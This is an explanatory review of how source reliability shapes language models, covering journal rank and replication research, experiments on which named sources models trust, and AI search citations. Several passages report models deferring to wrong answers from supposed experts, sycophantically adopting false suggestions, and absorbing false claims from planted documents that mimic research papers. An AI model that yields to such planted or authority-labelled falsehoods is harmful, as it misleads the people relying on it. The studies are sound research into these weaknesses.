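The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the training data for its Olmo language models. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced the first Olmo corpus, lists text from academic PDFs alongside a web crawl, code, Wikipedia and public domain books. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the pretraining mix for Olmo 2 as seven collections, including one of academic papers from many fields and another of papers from arXiv.

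Papers entered the training mix more easily than web pages. Web pages had to pass DCLM's classifier, which kept the top 10%, but papers were added as separate collections and were not ranked against them. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the whole mix once, so it processed each paper as often as each web page that had passed the filter.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later training stage with 100 billion tokens of text that the developers call high-quality. They judged quality by testing which datasets improved particular abilities, regardless of who wrote the text, and the resulting mix includes synthetic mathematics and reasoning problems.

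As far as these descriptions show, the developers do not weight papers by journal or citations, so a paper in *Nature* counts the same as one in a little-read journal. Weighting by journal would be an obvious refinement, and Google's raters already consider citations when they assess academics.

### Journal rank and sound methods

The usual measure of a journal's rank is its *impact factor*, roughly the average number of citations its articles from the previous two years receive in a year. In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) notes that the impact factor has many flaws but matches scientists' own sense of which journals are prestigious. It is therefore a good measure of prestige.

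Brembs, a neurobiologist, reviewed research on whether higher-ranked journals publish sounder work:

| What researchers examined | Result for higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|
| Computer models of molecules, based on crystallography | Five leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, were significantly below average |
| 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits | Smaller samples and more exaggerated effects |
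| Statistical power of 650 neuroscience studies | No relation |
| 2,671 publications on animal experiments | Less reporting of randomisation, no relation for blinding |
| Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two analyses, no relation in two |
| Duplicated images in biomedical papers | Fewer duplicates |

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The crystallography result is the strongest evidence, because the quality score adjusts for each molecule's complexity. The animal studies are weaker evidence, because scientists may have assigned animals at random without saying so in a short article.

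Brembs writes as an advocate, and his abstract describes the hierarchy of journals as a major threat to publicly funded science. The evidence fits his cautious conclusion, that reliability does not depend on the journal, better than his stronger one, that reliability often falls as rank rises. All these measures are also proxies, because a study's size and care do not determine whether its findings are correct.

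Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, found some evidence in a much larger sample that journal rank predicts reliability. They used data from software that had recalculated 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles on psychology and neuroscience. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result was statistically significant. These errors fell from roughly 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to a little under 2 in the highest. Brembs cites a study of 18 journals that found the opposite, but the larger sample deserves more weight.

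Most of the fall occurred between impact factors of 0 and 2, with virtually no difference above 2. In this data, rank helps identify the weakest journals but doesn't help in choosing among the rest. Papers in higher-ranked journals offered slightly weaker statistical evidence for their claims, though Dougherty and Horne consider the difference too small to matter in practice.

### Repeating the studies

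Replication, which means testing the same claim with new data, is a more direct check. Three early projects repeated experiments from leading journals. The original finding held up in 39% of the psychology experiments, 61% of 18 economics experiments and 62% of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, according to *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021). When researchers repeated 50 cancer biology experiments, fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times (2026).

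The largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises its results. The programme involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. With each paper counted once, 49% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Across 13 ways of defining a successful replication, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

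SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. Only 24% of 600 papers had data available. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got approximately the published result for 74% of them and precisely that result for 54%. They got approximately the published result for 91% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. Part of that gap is probably due to the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset rather than mistakes in the papers.

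In another test, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers using their own methods. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, no clear conclusion in 24% and the opposite conclusion in 2%.

In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared SCORE's repeatability results with other possible signs of a paper's credibility. The median strength of the correlations was only 0.08, although one reached 0.55.

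### What a failed replication means

A failed replication does not prove the original claim false. The replication may have been badly designed, or the effect may exist in one country or decade but not another. Tyner and colleagues also tested only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates due to chance.

An overestimate can make a real effect look false. Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.25 between two traits. A replication needs about 330 people to have a 99.6% chance (the median power of SCORE's replications) of detecting a correlation of that size. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same replication has only a 44% chance of finding a significant result, so it is more likely than not to fail even though the traits are related.

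Whether the paper was accurate then depends on which claim a reader takes from it. It was right that the traits are related but wrong that the correlation is 0.25. A language model trained on the paper could learn either claim, and someone deciding whether to pay for a treatment would care about the size of the effect.

### Citations

Citation counts measure the standing of a single paper, as links do for a web page. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations with replication outcomes for 80 papers from the three early projects. Half of the papers had replicated. Those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and the gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

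They suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results, which then attract citations. They could not test this explanation with their data.

The evidence that citations do not predict replication is stronger than the evidence that they predict failure. Dougherty and Horne looked at 190 replication attempts, 42% of which succeeded, and found no relation between success and citation counts. Studies in journals with higher impact factors tended to replicate less often, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the relation was real. In a subset of 100 studies, neither the first author's citations nor the prestige of the author's institution predicted the outcome.

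Results from other fields are mixed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that, in data from 2013 to 2020, models other researchers could reproduce received an average of 3.4 more citations than models they could not reproduce. But *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) compared published statements about protein interactions with large-scale experiments and found more errors in statements about more popular proteins. Researchers may value reproducible work when they need to build directly on a model, but be rewarded for speed when many teams are competing to study the same protein.

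### One manuscript under two names

Rank could fail to predict reliability partly because an author's standing influences peer review. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested for this influence in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance manuscript by two researchers at the same university. One, Vernon Smith, had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while the other, Sabiou Inoua, was early in his career and had 42.

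The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. Some saw only Smith's name on it, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. In the main comparison, nobody saw a name until after accepting the invitation, so the name could not affect who agreed to review:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
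|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings for specific qualities, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Since everyone read the same text, the name must have caused the difference.

The harm to unknown authors may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the researchers who agreed to review were more lenient, and the reviews of his version were no longer significantly worse than those of the anonymous version, though Smith's advantage remained.

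The reviewers' behaviour is partly reasonable, since anyone who knows a Nobel laureate's record has grounds to expect good work. But a reader who trusts a paper because Smith wrote it, and trusts it more because it passed peer review, has partly counted his name twice, because the name also influenced the reviewers. Goldman's argument about copied endorsements applies here too.

The experiment used a single manuscript and an unusually famous author, so the effect is probably smaller for most papers. It also can't show whether Smith's reviewers were too kind or Inoua's too harsh, because nobody knows how good the manuscript was.

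### Forecasting which studies will replicate

Another method is to ask researchers which findings they expect to replicate. In a prediction market, participants trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a study replicates. A price of 70 cents implies a forecast of roughly a 70% chance. Other projects use surveys or structured group discussions.

SCORE forecast whether papers would replicate using Replication Markets, which combined markets and surveys, and repliCATS, which used group discussion. Between them, the two methods covered 3,000 papers. Mody and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. The median share of correct predictions was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. Since about half of SCORE's papers replicated, someone who gave the same answer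 every time would be right about half the time, unless the 37 papers were unusual.

Both methods also had a median AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. An AUC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen paper that replicated would have a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 76% of the time.

The sample is small, so 27 correct out of 37 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 85%. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% and 78%, but those come from each method's best-performing metric, so the medians are a fairer guide.

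Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a separate test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Market prices correlated with replication outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26, though the survey correlation could easily be due to chance. They call the evidence only suggestive and say that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

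These forecasts seem to do better than journal rank, although the studies did not test both on the same papers. One likely reason is that forecasters can judge each claim, while an impact factor is the same for every paper in a journal.

Suppose two papers in the same journal each report a significant result. In this invented example, a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing such a result. The first paper tests a plausible idea, with a 50% chance of being true, in a study with 80% power. The second tests a surprising idea, with a 10% chance of being true, in a study with 30% power.

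| | Chance before the study | Power ÷ 5% | Chance after a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible idea, large study | 50% | 16 | 94% |
| Surprising idea, small study | 10% | 6 | 40% |

A forecaster who reads both papers can see the difference.

Some evidence suggests that such features matter. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers with higher statistical power were more likely to replicate. Market prices still predicted replication after controlling for power, so the traders were also using other information. Dougherty and Horne found that surprising results tended to replicate less often, though the evidence was weak. If prestigious journals prefer surprising results, that could offset the benefit of their stricter selection.

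### Could software do the forecasting?

A developer would need to assess millions of papers, too many for human forecasters. But Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's automated systems failed to tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

A later public contest had better results. Teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate, and the organisers scored them by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round. In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams did. The second set of claims was probably not much easier to predict, since the replication rate was 52% in the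 first round and 55% in the second, according to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*.

The improvement is real progress, but it may overstate how well the software performs, because picking each team's best model after seeing the outcomes favours models that were lucky. To use such a system as a filter, a developer would need to choose the model first and then test it on new claims.

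Too few studies have been replicated for replication records to replace forecasts. Even among 89 highly cited clinical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found only 24 with an eligible replication.

### Academic papers against other web pages

Academic papers may still be more reliable than average web pages. SCORE's organisers chose well-known journals, and all the papers had passed peer review. This range restriction can weaken the measured link between rank and reliability. Statistical errors fell between the lowest-ranked journals and the middle, which suggests that rank would predict reliability better in a wider comparison.

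SCORE's 49% is also not the accuracy rate of academic text, because the researchers usually tested one positive finding per paper, and a paper contains many routine statements about earlier work, methods and measurements. Suppose a paper makes 100 checkable statements, its main finding has an even chance of being true, and 98% of the routine statements are true. We would then expect over 97% of all its statements to be true. That figure is of little use to a reader who only wants the main finding, but it matters when a model learns general knowledge from the text.

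New findings are harder to get right than facts already in textbooks. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* argues that a low replication rate need not mean science is working badly. It simulates a system in which researchers mostly replicate the most cited findings. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in three years, so testing every result before publication would put effort into many findings that few people will ever use.

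Papers also give readers more to check. SCORE's replicators could repeat a study because its authors had described what they did, whereas an advertisement for a memory supplement may describe no study at all. A peer reviewer would probably reject that advertisement, even if reviewers are poor at telling good manuscripts apart.

These are good reasons to expect academic text to be more accurate than the average page on the same subject, but no study seems to have measured the difference. The 2010 study of children's health searches compared government, news and sponsored sites but did not include journals. A direct test could start with questions that large trials have settled, such as whether a vitamin prevents a disease. Researchers would collect what journal articles and ordinary web pages claimed before the trial, remove the source names, and have reviewers mark each claim against the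 result. They would need to track pages that merely repeat a journal article, since those are not independent.

### Corrections that a filter cannot see

Scientists correct many mistakes after publication, but the original text stays the same. A quality filter that uses only a paper's text gives it the same score before and after a failed replication. A retraction, in which a journal withdraws an article, does not change the score either, unless the extracted text includes the notice.

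Brembs puts retractions at about 0.05% of the literature, so a corpus of ten million papers might contain around 5,000 retracted ones. Developers could find many of them by matching the corpus against the Retraction Watch database, which has been free to use since 2023. Removing them would be worthwhile, especially medical papers with fabricated data, but it would hardly change the average accuracy of the corpus, because papers whose findings fail to replicate are far more common and journals rarely retract them.

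Later papers don't reliably supply the correction either. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. However, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 papers in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average decline of 14% in citations. Most citations still remain, so a model trained on the literature may read the original claim many times for each time it reads that the claim failed to replicate.

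Brembs's own review contains an error that was still in circulation after he corrected it. The review stated that *rejection* rates at the most prestigious journals had fallen below 10%. Later that year, Brembs (2018) published a *Corrigendum* explaining that he meant acceptance rates. The copy in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, has the original sentence, so training data that includes this copy would include the false claim that the most selective journals accept more than nine in ten manuscripts.

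## Which named sources language models believe

Search rankings, quality filters and the choice of collections determine what a language model reads. A source's name can also affect the model's answer when it is given two texts that disagree. In experiments that change the source's name but not the claim, most models tend to favour claims attributed to official and well-known sources. It is less clear whether this makes their answers more accurate, or how they acquire the tendency.

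### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. To isolate the effect of a source's name, they used facts that no model could have learned in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, two tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth.

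The sources, also fictional, included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers such as the "Hearthview District Daily Sun", private people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model received both tables, each with a source above it, and chose between answers A and B.

Schuster and colleagues looked at the probability that the model gives to each letter, not just at which one it picks. They defined the source preference as:

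preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

The subtraction removes other reasons for choosing A. Many models favour a table because of its position, for example, so the researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the registry disagrees with a social media user:

| Order of the tables | Registry's answer, no sources | Registry's answer, sources named | Change |
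|---|---|---|---|
| Registry first | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Registry second | 40% | 48% | +8 points |

The preference for the registry averages 10 points, even though the model still gives the user's answer slightly more probability in the second order.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the letters with numbers.

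The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. To check that the models were not just responding to big numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles had only a weak effect, so the models preferred "Prof. Evan Mason" only slightly over "Mr. Jared Baker".

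Sarah Kim does not exist, so neither date of birth is correct, and the experiment can't show that a model made an error. It shows that models favour some sources over others, which is often reasonable. Civil registries record births, so their dates deserve more trust than a stranger's. The researchers matched the agencies to the kind of entity, so models may favour government sources partly because they are relevant to the question, and not only because of their general standing. The researchers could separate the two effects by attributing a claim about a concert hall's capacity to the civil registry.

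Schuster and colleagues offered a third option, "Can't be answered", which a careful model might choose because it has no way to tell which table is right. Most models gave this option less than half of the probability, and the three OLMo models gave it about 1% or less. Eleven of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Weaker sources could overturn the ranking by repetition. The researchers set one table from a government agency against the same claim from social media in three forms:

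| What social media users contributed | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

Every model ended up favouring the social media answer in the first two cases, but in the third the models kept their original preference for the government.

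Goldman argued that a second witness adds evidence only if that witness is independent. But the models responded mostly to the amount of text. One user repeating a claim swayed them almost as much as two users agreeing on it, and naming two users without repeating the text had very little effect. This could be a problem in search results, where dozens of sites may carry the same press release.

The researchers first told the models that repetition should not influence their choice. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities as an unchanged copy of itself. They showed the copy each table once and showed the model in training one of the tables twice. The training examples used newspapers and private people, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

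Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government source was set against social media. When the government source was set against a table with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The model's preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, although the training was meant to leave it unchanged.

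Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment. Deleting duplicates is harder with real pages, because copies differ in wording and two reporters who independently confirm a fact provide more evidence than one.

### Real outlets and journals

Tests with invented names don't show how models treat sources that appear in their training data. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) studied real sources in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They gave 12 models pairs of stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different news outlet, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with academic venues and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

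Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the topic. Models chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but 19% of the time for computer vision. Others were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when it gave its X handle. Some models also weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt stated the age or the founding year.

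Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a site that presents left, centre and right-wing coverage of the same events. The models' choices depended more on the outlet than on the article, and telling them to ignore the outlet had little effect.

Researchers can also ask a model directly how credible an outlet is. Yang and Menczer (2025) did this with nine models in "Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models". The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79 on average but with human experts' ratings at only 0.50. Models that learn from similar web text can share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak support for a rating. Expert ratings are an imperfect standard too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of eight outlets with the judgements of models that process both images and text.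 It treats agreement as a match with one professional standard, not as proof that the ratings are correct.

A model's stated ratings may also differ from its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of these, the model stated the same preference that its answers showed, but more strongly, while in 38 it stated the opposite preference.

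### When one answer is right

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether deference causes errors. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle it. After each model answered, they told it in a second prompt that another assistant disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when they gave no other information about the assistant, and 16.9% when they described the assistant as a specialist in the field.

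The specialist label made four of the five models change their answers more often. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, because some of the extra changes corrected mistakes. Tang and Lin give the condition under which changing answers raises accuracy. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct. Changes help only if:

share of wrong answers changed / share of correct answers changed > a / (1 − a)

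In one test the specialist also gave a two-sentence argument. GPT-4o-mini's first answers were 91.8% correct, so to improve its accuracy it had to change wrong answers at more than 11 times the rate of correct ones. It changed 70.0% of the wrong answers and 27.7% of the correct ones, a ratio of only 2.5. It gained 5.7 points from corrections and lost 25.4 from new errors, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

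These losses depend heavily on the design, in which the specialist always contradicts the model. If the model is right 92% of the time, the supposed specialist is wrong 92% of the time. Real specialists don't always contradict the model. If a model were right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a specialist on 95%, with independent errors, they would disagree on 14% of the questions. The specialist would be right in about two-thirds of those cases, so the model would be more accurate if it deferred. The experiment is good evidence that a label alone influences models, but it can't show how much weight a real specialist deserves.

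A model that resists wrong answers from credible sources can also resist correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that four recent models adopted wrong answers more often from apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, than from the user. In one comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 27% of the suggestions from credible sources, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many useful corrections.

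Models respond to stated track records as well as to titles, though unevenly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told the model how often the source had been right. The table shows how often each model followed the wrong answer:

| Model | Source "20% reliable" | Source "50% reliable" | Source "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
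| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's errors at 90% source accuracy are partly excusable, because a source with that record would usually be right. Qwen's results are more worrying, because the model followed a poor source about as often as a good one.

Academic titles had a weak effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, possibly because having a doctorate doesn't make someone much more likely to know Sarah Kim's birthday. Relevant expertise had a much larger effect in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), whether or not the expert was right. A board-certified physician's endorsement of the correct answer to a medical question raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-R1 by 38 percentage points, while endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 36. A first-year medical student's endorsement made almost no difference either way.

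### False medical claims in hospital notes

The largest of these tests with right answers is "Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation" (Omar and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes the method. The researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. Some prompts were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, some came from social media and public forums, and others used 300 invented cases that doctors had checked.

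The models accepted a little under half of the false claims in the discharge notes but only about 9% of those in the social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

The claims also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of authority alone. A health myth that circulates on social media has often been corrected publicly, and a model may have learned those corrections in training. A false instruction invented for one patient's note has no public corrections, and the rest of the note is genuine. A fair comparison would put the same false claim in both formats.

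Another part of the study tested appeals to authority more directly. The researchers presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a faulty argument, such as a slippery slope. An appeal to authority raised acceptance by only about three percentage points above the neutral rate of 32%. An appeal to popularity lowered it to about 12%, perhaps because dubious health advice often claims that "everyone knows" something. These results suggest that much of the gap between notes and posts comes from something other than an explicit claim of authority.

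A model is often right to accept the contents of a discharge note, since a doctor who asks for a summary wants to know what is in the note. The danger is that the model passes on an error it could have recognised. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that such systems need safeguards that check medical claims before presenting them as fact. Such a check would apply to the recommendation itself, wherever it appeared.

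### References, tone and relevance

In an influential earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that the signs people use to judge credibility had little effect on models' answers. They collected web passages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. A passage's *win rate* was the share of these contests that it won.

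They then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting them in a neutral tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate considerably. In most of the models they tested, though not GPT-4, passages worded more like the question also won more often.

This does not contradict the later findings about named sources, because Wan and colleagues left the web addresses out of the prompts. A passage could cite a study, but the prompt did not say whether the passage came from Reuters or a blog. The models tested, which included Llama 2 and an early version of Claude, are also old. Because the questions were contentious, a high win rate does not show whether a passage was right.

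Newer systems that search for and combine documents seem more responsive to format. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted misleading documents and measured how often six such systems adopted the false claims. The average rate was 61% when the document looked like a research paper, 53% for a blog, 44% for a news article and 38% for a social media post. Research papers had the highest rate and social media posts the lowest in all six systems. But the average rates don't fully follow prestige, because the rate was higher for blogs than for news articles.

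The most likely reason for the difference from Wan and colleagues' result is that a whole document formatted as a paper is a stronger cue than a few references added to a web passage. Changes in the models could also contribute. Rerunning the 2024 experiment on current models, with and without the web addresses, would help separate these explanations.

### How training could teach reliability

A model may prefer official sources because it has learned that they tend to be right, rather than because it has absorbed their prestige. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training can produce such an effect.

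The researchers began with facts about 4,000 famous people and gave most of the people invented aliases. The training text contained definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second tag never did.

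In a second round of training, the model received new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often when the definition had the first tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference from how well each tag had matched the answers in the first round.

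The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also grew as the match between tag and answers became more consistent. However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly which person an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

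Web addresses could act as such tags in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested something similar in "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" by training models on invented biographies. The useful biographies appeared many times, while a much larger body of "junk" biographies rarely repeated. The junk greatly reduced how much the models learned from the useful biographies, but putting a label such as a web domain in front of the useful ones recovered much of the loss. The models used the label to identify which texts were worth memorising. Because the junk wasn't false, the experiment shows that models can learn selectively, but not that they can detect errors.

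Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages in "Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training". They placed each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on a third less text matched the test results of one trained without addresses.

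In that paper, replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well, so the models could benefit from knowing which pages shared a source without recognising its name. But adding a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, to a prompt improved the finished model's answers to general knowledge questions. No such site was in the training data, so the model must have responded to the words in the name.

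### Track record or rank?

Schuster and colleagues' results fit both explanations, accuracy and prestige. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights is fictional, so it has no track record. A model could favour it because text by and about real registries tends to be accurate, or because people write about official bodies with respect. The preference for newspapers with large circulations looks more like a response to prestige, but it could also arise if widely read newspapers were more accurate in the training data.

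Even a learned track record would differ from the kind Goldman and Tetlock had in mind. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a reliable tag was one that agreed with the rest of the training text, which was not itself checked for accuracy. If most pages repeat an error, a source that gets the fact right will look unreliable. The filters that shape the training text could make this worse by removing pages that support the minority view.

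Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on text about four invented newspapers:

| | Claims agree with the rest of the text | Claims conflict with the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Other pages praise the paper | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
| Other pages never mention the paper | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |

They would then give the model new claims on which Paper 2 and Paper 3 disagree. A model that had learned rank would favour Paper 2, and one that had learned track records would favour Paper 3. The researchers could distinguish agreement from accuracy by adding a fifth paper that is right about facts that most of the training text gets wrong, and testing it on claims they can check independently.

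A second test could use real outlets. Researchers could compare pairs that are equally famous but differ in the share of their claims that are true, and pairs that are equally accurate but differ in fame. They would need to check the claims individually, since ratings of whole outlets may already include reputation. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that does part of this. It attributes altered answers to real news sites with outside reliability scores, and distinguishes models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but underuse that judgment.

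Most of the experiments that mention a source's record state it in the prompt. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges that its design measures sensitivity to descriptions of a source, and suggests tests in which sources have a stable reliability that models can learn. For example, a model might see 50 of a source's past answers alongside the correct ones, then decide whether to follow the source on a new question. If a famous source had got 20 of the 50 right and an unknown one 45, a model that still followed the famous source would be giving fame more weight than a record it had just seen.

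None of these experiments changed a pretraining filter and then measured which sources the resulting model favoured. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base but with different later training, and found markedly different preferences. So pretraining can't be the whole explanation, and a test of filters would have to keep later training the same.

Hugging Face's comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu used matching models that differed only in whether an educational-value classifier had filtered their training text. Researchers could give both models the same later training and run Schuster and colleagues' test on them. If the model trained on filtered text showed a stronger preference for government agencies and newspapers, the filter would be the likely cause. Those models have only 1.7 billion parameters, and Khan and colleagues found weak preferences in small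 models, so a convincing test might need larger ones.

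## What AI search answers cite, and whether it makes them accurate

An AI search product searches the web and answers a user's question with links to its sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, are the most widely seen example, and ChatGPT and Perplexity offer similar products. In the laboratory tests of source preference, a model chose between two texts, but an AI search product draws on the whole web, so both a search engine's ranking and the model's own choices shape the answer. Audits show that these products cite famous institutions alongside YouTube videos and Facebook posts. In a large study of health questions, the standing of the cited pages was almost unrelated to the quality of the answer.

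### From question to cited answer

Google explains the process in a guide for website owners, using the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds:

1. The model writes several related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google calls this query fan-out.
2. Google's ordinary ranking systems find pages for these searches.
3. Google's systems review the information on those pages, and the model writes an answer.
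4. Links to supporting pages appear with the answer.

Authority signals affect AI search answers mainly through ranking. Google (2026) told the UK's competition regulator that it designs its algorithms to return results of the quality its rater guidelines describe, and that quality includes E-E-A-T. AI Overviews use this ranking system unchanged and add a summary, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) promises an even higher bar for reliable sources on health, money and other YMYL topics.

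Before the ranking, the model generates the search queries, so a page that ranks first for "remove weeds without chemicals" can enter the answer even if it is far from the top for the original question. After the ranking, the model selects which passages to use. Google's *AI features and your website* says that the models identify more supporting pages while producing the answer, so a link may not show where a sentence came from.

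The links are also an incomplete record of what the model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a model apparently visited from the ones it cited. Citation audits therefore measure the sources readers see, which may differ from those that shaped the answer.

### Which sites the answers cite

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending Google searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 65% of the searches phrased as questions. A typical overview cited eight pages.

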